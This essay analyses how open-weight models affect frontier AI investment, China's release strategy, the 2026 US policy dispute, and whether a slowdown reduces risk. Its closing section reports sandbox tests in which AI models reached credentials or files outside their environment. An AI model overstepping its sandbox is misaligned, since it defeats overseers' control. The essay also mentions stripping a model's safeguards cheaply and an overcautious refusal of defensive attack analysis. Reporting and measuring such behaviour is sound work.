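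Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees with Ball that open-weight models discourage frontier spending, but he welcomes the effect. He writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that slower progress at the frontier would give society more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring, and that open models keep power from concentrating in a few labs. Lambert isn't campaigning for a pause, and he wants American companies to keep making the best models. Few organizations that want a slowdown have taken up the argument. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, most AI safety groups have stayed quietly neutral about open models.

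Ball's employer, OpenAI, sells closed models, so he has a conflict of interest. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open weights, and Lambert says Ball personally supports open models.

### From a free model to a smaller training run

The argument is that open-weight models are a free substitute for frontier developers' models, which limits what those developers can charge. They therefore expect less revenue from their next model and find it harder to raise money to build it. With less money, they buy fewer chips and train smaller models.

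**Prices.** *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open releases limit what closed developers can charge for a given quality because customers could switch, even if none do. Prices in July 2026 fit this argument. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its new model, by 80% three weeks after launch. The company credited more efficient serving, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese models. DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for the amount of output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

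Such comparisons exaggerate the savings when the cheaper model needs more output to do the same job. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, at $30. If K3 uses twice as many tokens on a task, the customer saves nothing on output, and both Ball and Thompson say that K3 uses a lot of tokens. Competition is stiffer among cheaper models. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash nearly matched OpenAI's Luna on one index of ability and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price.

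*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, while price cuts explained almost none of it. So models lose revenue mostly because better ones come out, whether open or closed.

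Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the best open model closed about half its gap with the frontier. Using its model of demand, the team estimates that this raises the share that a closed model loses each year to cheap alternatives from 41% to 66%, if nothing else changes.

A model can lose market share and still earn as much money if the market grows. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model that was still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had at the start. The 8% figure understates the drop for developers, because OpenRouter grew faster than they did. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the drop would have been 67–78%. However, large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy through OpenRouter, and they probably switch models more slowly.

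Ball had also written in June that labs have a few months after releasing a model to recover much of its cost before competition reduces their margins (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was complaining about government delays, but a strong open model also shortens that period by bringing competition sooner.

Lambert argues that lower margins would reduce investment because labs would have less profit to put into their next models, and investors who expect lower long-run profits would offer less money. He thinks this will delay the most transformative AI, but not by enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

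Capex pays for the chips that serve customers as well as those that train models, and open models need chips to serve customers too. If lower prices attract enough new users, total capex could rise while the budget for frontier training falls. A slowdown depends on spending on training and research, which Ball's remark about capex does not quite address.

The profits could also move to other companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) compares open models with open-source software, which generally shifted profits toward companies that controlled distribution, infrastructure or customers. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) gives the example of Linux, a free operating system that became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. The profits may still pay for frontier training if they go to a company like Google, which runs a cloud business and also trains frontier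 models, but probably won't if they go to companies that only host other people's models.

### A model of the decision to upgrade

Jessica Taylor, who posts online as jessicata, published a simple model in 2024 that shows when a free competitor weakens the incentive to train a better model. Let *f*(*x*) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost *x* to train. If the best open model cost *x* and a company sells a closed model that cost *y*, which is more, a customer will pay at most the difference in value. With *n* identical customers over *m* days, the company's revenue is

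*nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)).

A better open model raises *f*(*x*) and lowers this revenue. But suppose the company is deciding whether to train an even better model at cost *z*. The upgrade adds

*nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) − *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) = *nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)).

The open model's value cancels out. It takes the same amount from the company's revenue with or without the upgrade.

For example, suppose a company has a million customers for 360 days. The open model is worth $4 a day to each customer, the company's current model $5, and its upgrade $7. The company can charge $1 a day for its current model and earn $360 million, or charge $3 a day for the upgrade and earn $1,080 million. Upgrading adds $720 million, and it would add the same amount if no open model existed.

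The result changes if the company expects an open model to overtake its current one. Suppose developers release an open model worth $6 after 180 days, halfway through the period. The current model then earns $180 million before the release and nothing afterwards, because nobody pays for a model that is worse than a free one. The upgrade earns $540 million before the release and $180 million after it, when its advantage over the open model has shrunk to $1. That is $720 million in total, so upgrading now adds only $540 million.

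| Daily value of the best open model | Revenue from the current model | Revenue from the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No open model | $1,800 million | $2,520 million | $720 million |
| $4 throughout | $360 million | $1,080 million | $720 million |
| $4, then $5 | $180 million | $900 million | $720 million |
| $4, then $6 | $180 million | $720 million | $540 million |
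| $4, then $7 | $180 million | $540 million | $360 million |

If the upgrade costs $600 million, the company should build it in the first three cases but not in the last two. An open model that never overtakes the company's current model lowers its total profit but leaves the gain from upgrading unchanged. An expected release that does overtake it lowers both. In general, if the new open model is worth *f*(*x*′) and arrives after *k* days, and its value lies between those of the current model and the upgrade, upgrading adds

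*nk*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)) + *n*(*m* − *k*)(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)).

Lower total profit can still discourage the upgrade even when the gain from it is unchanged. With no open model, the company could pay $600 million for the upgrade out of the $1,800 million it earns. With an open model worth $4, it earns only $360 million and has to raise the rest. Investors should be willing to provide it, since the upgrade brings in more than it costs, but they may doubt the forecast or want a large share of the company. Lambert's point about reinvested profits therefore depends on how hard it is to raise outside money.

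The example also answers Stout's objection that Ball can't claim both that frontier models remain very valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to build them. The upgrade is worth $7 a day to customers throughout, but the company can charge only $3 for it at first and $1 later. A model can be very valuable and still be a poor investment if a free one can soon do most of the same work.

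The expected release discourages modest improvements more than large ones. Suppose the company could also choose a smaller upgrade, worth $6 a day. If the open model stayed at $4 throughout, moving from $5 to $6 would add $360 million, and so would moving from $6 to $7. If an open model worth $6 arrives halfway through, the first step adds only $180 million, but the second still adds $360 million. A company that can afford the large improvement may therefore still make it (see the next section). Similarly, Zhang and colleagues find in their estimates of demand that a company whose rivals keep pace with it earns more by jumping ahead or falling back than by staying level with them.

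Distillation would strengthen the disincentive. In the example, the new open model arrives whether or not the company upgrades. Suppose instead that its developers can build it only by distilling the upgrade. If the company doesn't upgrade, the open model stays at $4 and the current model earns the full $360 million. Upgrading then adds $360 million, half of the original gain, because the company helps to create its own competitor. This scenario may overstate the problem, since neither Ball nor Lambert thinks that distillation explains most of K3's ability.

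### Testing the assumptions

Taylor's model assumes that only one company sells closed models. If a rival offers a closed model worth $6 and would sell it for almost nothing rather than lose customers, the company can charge only about $1 for its upgrade, whether the open model is worth $4 or $6. The open model makes no difference in that case, because the rival has already forced the price down. Taylor answers that closed models are good at different things, so each company has something like a monopoly over part of the market. That is partly true, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete directly for many of the same customers, so some of the pressure Ball blames on open models would exist without them.

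Gan's model of a race between three labs does include competition, and in it openness slows development for a different reason. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also bring the danger closer for all of them at once, so each would take the whole danger into account. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common limit.

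Gan argues that real releases fall short of this ideal because labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, and because foreign rivals can use what they publish. Kimi K3 also falls short because it comes from a follower, while the leading labs keep their best models closed. In Gan's calibration, a four-month lead still multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.35. Releasing a model's weights also doesn't reveal all the research behind it.

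The example assumes that customers are identical, but real customers have different needs. Suppose that 800,000 of the million customers have everyday tasks, for which the upgraded model is worth $5, the same as the current one. The other 200,000 do difficult work, for which it is worth $15. The average is still $7, and upgrading still adds $720 million, all of it from the customers with difficult work. If the open model improves halfway through to $5 on everyday tasks only, the company loses $144 million whether or not it upgrades, so the gain from upgrading stays at $720 million.

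So an open model can take most of a company's customers without reducing the company's incentive to upgrade, as long as it doesn't match the company on work where customers want something better. That condition may not hold for long. On OpenRouter, frontier models lose share fastest in programming, where their share halves in about nine weeks, while their share of translation doesn't fall at all.

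The example assumes that models cost nothing to run. An open model is free to download, but someone has to pay for the chips that run it. If open and closed models cost the same to run, the cost cancels out and the example's result doesn't change. If the open model is cheaper to run, the company must lower its price by the difference to keep its customers.

Serving costs also make price cuts hurt profits more. If a company spends 50 cents serving work it sells for a dollar, a 20% price cut lowers its margin on that work from 50 cents to 30, and it has to sell two thirds more work to earn the same profit. Thompson thinks the leading labs can sell that much more once they have enough chips, because he expects the market for running models to grow much faster than the cost of training them. He also thinks they are probably among the cheapest suppliers of frontier-quality work, which would let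 them make money at prices that would ruin a less efficient competitor.

For now, a shortage of chips protects frontier developers' prices, because a free model puts little pressure on them if nobody has the capacity to run it. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3. If the shortage is keeping prices high, the effect Ball describes would become stronger as companies build more data centers.

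**Profit as the only motive.** A frontier developer also uses its models for its own research. If the company in the example thinks the upgrade would save it $200 million in developing later models, the total gain is $740 million even when an open model worth $6 arrives halfway through. That is more than the $600 million cost, so the company goes ahead. An open model reduces this internal value only if it would help the company's researchers just as much. As AI systems do more of the research, price competition may therefore affect a smaller share of a new model's value.

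Some developers also want to reach superintelligence first, or to make sure that somebody less careful doesn't. Others are part of companies that make their money elsewhere and can afford to lose money on AI for years. One reader of Taylor's post added that startup founders tend to be very confident of success, so bad news about profits may take a long time to change their plans. Investors may be less patient, and a company that needs their money can't ignore them, however strongly its leaders believe in its mission.

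### Is it a deliberate strategy?

If free models weaken investment in frontier AI, a rival country might release them for that purpose. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel compares China's open models with its subsidized manufacturing, which undercut foreign competitors and left China with 80% of the world's solar supply chain. According to bturtel, a price war would hurt American companies more because American AI depends on investors who expect a profit, while Chinese development depends more on government priorities. The writer, whose own startup builds on open models, admits that China's intent is unproven and doubts that the method would work nearly as well as it did in manufacturing, because American technology giants have other income and know what is at stake.

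Thompson offers a more specific motive, which is that cheap AI, wherever it came from, would benefit robotics and the other physical industries in which China leads. A company often gains in this way when a product used alongside its own becomes cheap, because demand for its own product rises. Thompson thinks China also wants to keep the United States from gaining a one-sided advantage, and that free models weaken the American labs. The reasoning about demand also applies to some American companies. Nvidia can offer cheap open models because it earns its money from chips, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

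Other explanations for China's open releases don't involve a plan to hurt anyone. Shao and Graylin say openness didn't come from "some grand strategy". They say American export controls left Chinese companies short of chips, and releasing weights let them rely on cloud providers abroad to run their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar point in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, and adds that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3 after others begin hosting it. Lambert, who has visited many Chinese labs, thinks they first released their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback. Even Ball thinks Beijing tolerates open releases mostly because it fails to see how powerful AI could become.

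Xi Jinping publicly endorsed open-source AI in the same week that Moonshot unveiled K3. Within days, Alibaba promised to release the weights of its largest model, after keeping such models closed earlier in the year. Thompson suspects that the endorsement and Alibaba's promise are connected. If he is right, the Chinese government now influences what companies release, but that doesn't show that the government wants to reduce American investment.

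Stout thinks the accusation of dumping, or selling below cost to ruin competitors, is nearly self-defeating, because a company that dumps normally hopes to raise its prices later, and it can't do that with a model anyone can copy. This is a good objection to the claim that Moonshot expects to profit by driving OpenAI out of business. It is weaker against Thompson's theory, in which China recovers the cost by selling more robots, and weaker still if a government would accept the loss for the sake of national power. On the public evidence, shortages of chips and customers are enough to explain the releases, and the harm to American investment looks more like a welcome side effect than the purpose.

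### Why developers give their models away

A developer's motive for releasing a model's weights doesn't change the effect on a closed lab's profits, but it helps determine whether the releases will continue. Economists have tried to work out when a release makes sense for the developer.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a company that looks at the best existing open model before deciding whether to build its own. A good enough open model can therefore deter the company from building a new one, much as Ball fears. If the company does build one, it can keep the model closed for a time and sell access, or release it and benefit from other people's improvements. The paper also finds that for-profit organizations are 14–18% less likely than others to release a model openly.

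Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness. Their preliminary estimates put the immediate benefits at less than half the immediate cost. They attribute the remaining benefits to what developers learn from the people who adapt their models, which helps them improve the next generation and win more users. A developer that gives its models away is therefore also investing in later generations, and may stop giving them away if it no longer expects to compete.

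The threat of competition doesn't always lower prices straight away. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a developer that expects a competitor to arrive. It sets a fee and decides how much technical information to publish, and a business customer then adapts its model. Publishing more helps the customer now, but also makes it easier to switch to the competitor later. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns from using its model:

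- If the customer learns little, the developer can't profitably keep it. It publishes everything and charges a high fee until the customer leaves.
- If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make switching harder.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers its fee to encourage use, and can afford to publish more because the customer's experience ties it to the model.

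The developer responds to future competition with a low price only in the last case. In the first, it earns as much as it can before the competitor arrives, which resembles Ball's description of labs recovering their costs in the first few months.

These models also suggest that releasing weights suits followers better than leaders. Ball notes that few people would pay for a Chinese model that isn't at the frontier, so a company that is behind gives up little revenue by releasing its weights. A company with one of the best models gives up much more. Jamison and Yu cite evidence from Habibi that the incentive to release a model's weights may weaken as the model approaches the frontier. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark, its 2026 model, private.

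Open models put the most pressure on frontier prices when they are close to the frontier, which is also when their developers have the most to gain by keeping the weights private. Moonshot released K3's weights anyway, perhaps because it couldn't have served all the customers who wanted the model. With more chips, it might have kept K3 closed. American export controls on chips may therefore be helping to sustain the competition from free models that Ball says will reduce American investment.

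## The case that open-weight models speed development or weaken a slowdown

Open-weight models can reduce what a frontier model earns and still speed up frontier development. They may push companies to work harder to stay ahead, make research cheaper, attract money from governments and chip sellers, and raise demand for computing power. Separately, they might undermine a slowdown chosen by governments or companies, even if Ball is right about investment.

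### Spending more to stay ahead

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought it discouraged innovation by taking away the innovator's profits. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist also has a weak incentive to innovate, because its new product partly replaces one that was already profitable. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed.

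*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two arguments. A company's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it would earn with the innovation and what it would earn without it. Competition reduces both amounts. If it reduces earnings without the innovation more than earnings with it, the company has more reason to innovate, an effect the economists call "escaping competition".

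This effect couldn't occur in the previous section's example, because customers would pay whatever a model was worth to them beyond the free alternative. Suppose instead that they can't afford more than $4 a day for any model. The company still has a million customers for 360 days, and can spend $600 million to raise its model's daily value from $5 to $7.

| Daily value of the open model | Daily price of the current model | Daily price of the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
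| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No open model | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| $2 | $3 | $4 | $360 million |
| $3 | $2 | $4 | $720 million |
| $4 | $1 | $3 | $720 million |
| $5 | $0 | $2 | $720 million |
| $6 | $0 | $1 | $360 million |
| $7 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without a free competitor, the company can charge $4 whether or not it upgrades, so it has no reason to pay for the upgrade. The upgrade becomes profitable if the company faces an open model worth $3 to $5, but not if the open model is worth more.

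Aghion and his coauthors found a curve of this shape in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it, and measured competition by profit margins. Innovation was highest where margins were around 5% of sales, and lower where they were wider or thinner. The curve looked much the same when the economists used privatizations and other policy changes to isolate the effect of competition. They argue that a company level with its rivals innovates to get ahead of them, but one that is behind gains little by catching up if competition will then keep its profits low.

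The escape effect is therefore most likely at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were close competitors throughout 2026. It is less likely at a closed developer that trails the best open model and would have to spend heavily to match a free model. Writing in Interconnects in July, Lambert ranked Kimi K3 above the best models from SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. But if a trailing company gives up, its chips can still go to the leaders. Thompson notes in Stratechery that SpaceXAI and Meta were already selling computing capacity to Anthropic.

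This effect can outweigh lost revenue only if a leading developer stays ahead of free models long enough to recover the cost of each upgrade. That is hard to do if open models trail by only about four months.

A short lead may also make companies hurry, since each week of delay uses up part of the few months that Ball says they have to recover their costs. A week is about 6% of a 120-day period but only 3% of a 240-day one. This pressure is weaker if the open competitor's developers must distill the new model, because they can't start until it is released, so a delay postpones the company's income without reducing it.

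### Cheaper research

Open releases spread ideas as well as finished models. Lambert gives the example of Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient design for part of a language model, which researchers introduced in late 2024. By mid-2026, related designs were in Kimi K3 and Alibaba's latest Qwen models. Moonshot says its changes to K3's design and training made the model about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as the company's previous generation.

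If a leader could apply that whole gain to the $600 million upgrade, and compute were the only cost, the upgrade would cost $240 million. The company would then upgrade even if an open competitor had cut the gain from upgrading to $360 million. If the gain from upgrading were $540 million, cutting the upgrade's cost by just over 10% would be enough to justify it.

But Moonshot's figure compares K3 with its own earlier model, and the leaders may already have methods as good. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz quotes Gavin Leech's rough guess that about 10% of K3's unexpectedly large benchmark gains came from innovations Western labs didn't already have. Shared research can therefore help followers a great deal without helping the leaders much. Much of this benefit also comes from technical papers rather than the weights. Mowshowitz thinks open releases were historically important in helping others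 catch up, but that if frontier models had to be open, the loss of profit would probably matter more.

Knowledge also passes from closed models to open ones through distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on September 8, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3, and Leech estimated that it accounted for 15% of the unexpected gains.

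These views differ less than they seem, because a company might build most of a model's ability itself and still depend on distillation for the expensive last step to near-frontier performance, as Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler describe it in a passage Thompson quotes. American open-model developers then learn from the Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used them to get started on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Both practices mainly bring followers closer to the frontier, and they move the frontier itself only if the leaders respond by spending more.

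### Money that doesn't depend on selling models

A government that wants AI for its army or its industries may keep funding models that earn nothing. In a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that leading Chinese developers were bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, argues that open models reinforce China's industrial dominance and that wide adoption helps developers improve them. By March, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

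This support sustains competition from free models, but so far it has mostly funded developers behind the frontier. To offset the revenue that leading developers lose, a government would have to cover their shortfall, which could cost much less than funding a whole model. If an upgrade costs $600 million and brings in $540 million, a subsidy of just over $60 million is enough. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But promoting existing models doesn't pay for developing the next frontier model.

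Sellers of chips and cloud services also profit when free models increase demand for their products. But closed labs are large customers too, so a chip seller gains only if new users buy more chips than the closed labs stop buying. At a 50% profit margin, it needs $1.2 billion in additional sales to recover the cost of a $600 million model, and sales that go to its competitors don't count. Nvidia might recover the cost because it supplies so much of the market. Mowshowitz accepts that large companies often pay for free infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but doubts that such funding could sustain current levels of AI investment.

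### More use and more chips

Open models need chips too, so total demand for computing could rise if lower prices attract enough new users. The asset manager Vontobel writes in *Open vs. closed models* that the case for investing in AI depends on whether demand grows faster than prices fall.

Frontier training needs a stricter condition. Suppose a company sells 100 million units of AI work at $1 each and spends 50 cents to serve each one. An open competitor forces the price down to 75 cents, and use rises by 60%. Revenue grows from $100 million to $120 million, and the company needs 60% more chips to serve its customers. But the amount left over for research and training falls from $50 million to $40 million. If the price falls from *p* to *p*′ and serving a unit costs *c*, use must grow by a factor of

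(*p* − *c*)/(*p*′ − *c*)

just to keep that amount the same. Here use would have to double. If the company could cut its serving cost to 40 cents, however, a 60% increase in use would leave it with $56 million, more than before.

While chips are scarce, users of open models compete with frontier developers for them, which makes training more expensive. But once supply catches up, companies could use some of the chips they bought to serve customers for training instead.

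### The published replies to Ball

Stout disputes Ball's claim most directly. He compares open models to Linux and argues that customers who leave frontier models for free ones have decided the extra ability isn't worth the price, and "that is competition, not communism". This is a reasonable defense of open models, but it doesn't refute Ball's prediction about investment, because investors have less reason to fund extra ability that customers won't pay for.

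Thompson, who doesn't mention Ball, challenges the idea that cheap models would ruin the leading labs. He imagines three suppliers that can make a unit of the same commodity for $10, $15 and $20. If customers need all three, the price is $20, and the cheapest supplier makes a $10 profit on each unit. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic are among the cheapest suppliers, in which case they can stay profitable. But such a market rewards lower costs more than greater ability, so his argument supports frontier investment only if being ahead also lowers a company's costs. He thinks it does, because the leaders serve each level of ability for months before their rivals and use their best models to reduce costs.

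Lambert agrees with Ball about frontier spending, so his essay isn't a rebuttal. *Open-source communism*, a post by the blogger continuouswritting, points out that Google, Microsoft and Meta develop free programming languages because they profit from what people build with them. The comparison with frontier models is weak because a programming language costs far less to develop.

These replies show that the size of the revenue loss depends on how long leaders stay ahead, how fast demand grows, and who else will pay, but none of them shows that the opposing effects are larger than the loss.

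### Why open weights make a deliberate slowdown harder

If a law or agreement limits frontier development, companies must slow down regardless of how much their models earn. Open weights then matter mainly because they make the limit harder to enforce.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw their copies or add safeguards to them. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The House committee says users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

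**Continuing misuse.** Pausing frontier development wouldn't stop people from finding new uses for the models they already have. Over several days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The think tank CNAS (2026) had warned in June that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, Mowshowitz estimated a chance of about 10% that people would regret the release and about 2% that it would prove a rather serious mistake. A pause couldn't undo the release of a model's weights, but if it covered open-weight developers, it could prevent the release of more dangerous models.

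**Catching up.** The earlier arithmetic about China's progress also applies to open models. If they are four months behind and only closed developers slow to half speed, they catch up in eight months, or in 16 if half of their progress comes from copying closed models. Lambert calls the delay between a closed model and its open equivalent a "natural buffer" because it gives society time to prepare. A slowdown that didn't cover open developers would use up this buffer.

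An open-weight model lets someone skip most of a forbidden training run. The draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model would be much easier to break in secret than its main limit on new models, because the largest undeclared cluster could reach the first limit in about ten weeks but would need about two years to reach the second.

Open models would also weaken a waiting period. By the earlier formula, a 60-day wait for a model that doubles the speed of research delays the next model by 30 days. If researchers can meanwhile use an open model that makes them 1.5 times as fast, the delay falls to 15 days. In general, with a speed-up of *s* from the new model and *r* from the open one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

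*w*(1 − *r*/*s*) days.

### What openness offers in return

Supporters of open models worry that a slowdown managed by a few closed developers would leave those companies in control of the technology. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that such concentration could let the companies shape regulation to keep out new competitors. Models that anyone can run give other companies and countries an alternative.

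Outsiders can also study an open model's internal workings, which they can't do through a paid service. This would be especially useful during a pause, because a model would stay near the frontier long enough for researchers to study it thoroughly. Developers could provide some of the same benefit by giving researchers access to private weights, though the developers would then choose which researchers got access.

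Open models can help defenders as well. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out, so the company used a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. But defenders don't always benefit as much as attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. The comparison with open-source software, whose users can fix flaws that others find, is also limited because an attacker can keep using the old version of a model after its developer releases a safer one.

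These benefits are strongest for models that don't add much to an attacker's abilities. A slowdown could allow the release of those models and still restrict the most dangerous ones, if someone tested each model before release.

### The dispute over restricting open models in 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models. One proposal would have required American companies hosting them to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Other officials blocked these efforts. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

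K3 revived the idea in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the government might ban advanced Chinese models. Two days later, Kratsios made his distillation accusation and also said Moonshot had used export-controlled chips in Thailand. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible.

Technology companies responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signers acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after release, but opposed banning open weights. They argued that open models increase competition, help defenders and avoid dependence on a few closed providers. They also defended distillation as a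 common technique and wanted narrower legal measures against its unlawful use. Many signers sell chips or cloud services. In a New York Times report summarized by The Decoder, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money and market power.

**Anthropic's position.** Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. On July 27 Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese military. He wanted stricter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could stop a dangerous release before it became irreversible,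 but he accepted that they would have to be global to work. If Ball is right, a crackdown on distillation could also speed up frontier development, because leading labs would keep their advantage longer and earn more from each model.

In August the White House settled on a voluntary security review of closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the unpublished framework says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The government's strongest action was the November rule on chips in data centers abroad.

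Listing a company might not have done much anyway. Zhipu was already on the list when it released its September model. Stout points out that a listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading public weights, and that the law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that it's unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech. Governments can control chips and paid access to models more easily than public weights.

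The dispute continued into December. On November 20 the House committees recommended building competitive American open models, tracking where companies use Chinese ones, and penalizing illicit distillation. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Beijing may be the first to restrict the supply of open-weight models. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open weights, and some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If China stopped releasing its best models, American frontier developers would lose their strongest free competitors, but anyone who had downloaded the earlier models could keep using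 them.

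## Whether the time gained would reduce the risk

Even a slowdown that covered every developer, open or closed, would only postpone the danger unless people used the delay to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues think researchers could need decades to learn how to control superintelligence, and want to hold it back until then. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Some opponents of a slowdown think safety research advances only when researchers have more capable models to study, so extra time would achieve little.

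The first two answers differ largely because their proponents disagree about what is missing. Amodei wrote in November that developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small". By this he meant training models carefully, being able to look inside them, and being willing to hold them back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that developers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. A year could make a large difference if developers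 mostly need to apply known methods more carefully, but if they need a scientific discovery, nobody can say how long it will take.

### Why a pause made less sense in 2023

Amodei says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

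A hypothetical timeline supports his argument about 2023. Suppose that models worth studying arrive in 2026 and models able to cause a catastrophe arrive in 2028. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both by six months, so researchers would still have had two years to study the first models before the second arrived. Halving the speed of development from 2026 would delay only the second, to 2030, giving researchers four years. The 2023 pause would still have given six more months to legislators and to researchers whose work didn't depend on strong models.

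The two extra years would have some value, because safety researchers need time to run experiments on any model. But they could well be worth less than the first two, because progress also depends on how capable the available models are. If it depended only on that, as the opponents claim, four years would achieve no more than two.

### How fast safety work moves

Developers can correct some faults quickly. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox (a closed test environment) with deliberate gaps, and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, did it in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

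That is a twelvefold improvement between two versions of the same model, and the newer one was also better at finding software flaws. The improvement shows that a developer can greatly reduce a fault it knows about and can measure. But Anthropic did this without an industry-wide slowdown, so opponents of a slowdown can cite it too. The comparison doesn't show whether more time would have lowered the rate further, or whether the fix would hold in a much stronger model. A rate of 3.1% still matters for agents that work unsupervised, since a thousand similar opportunities would produce about 31 violations.

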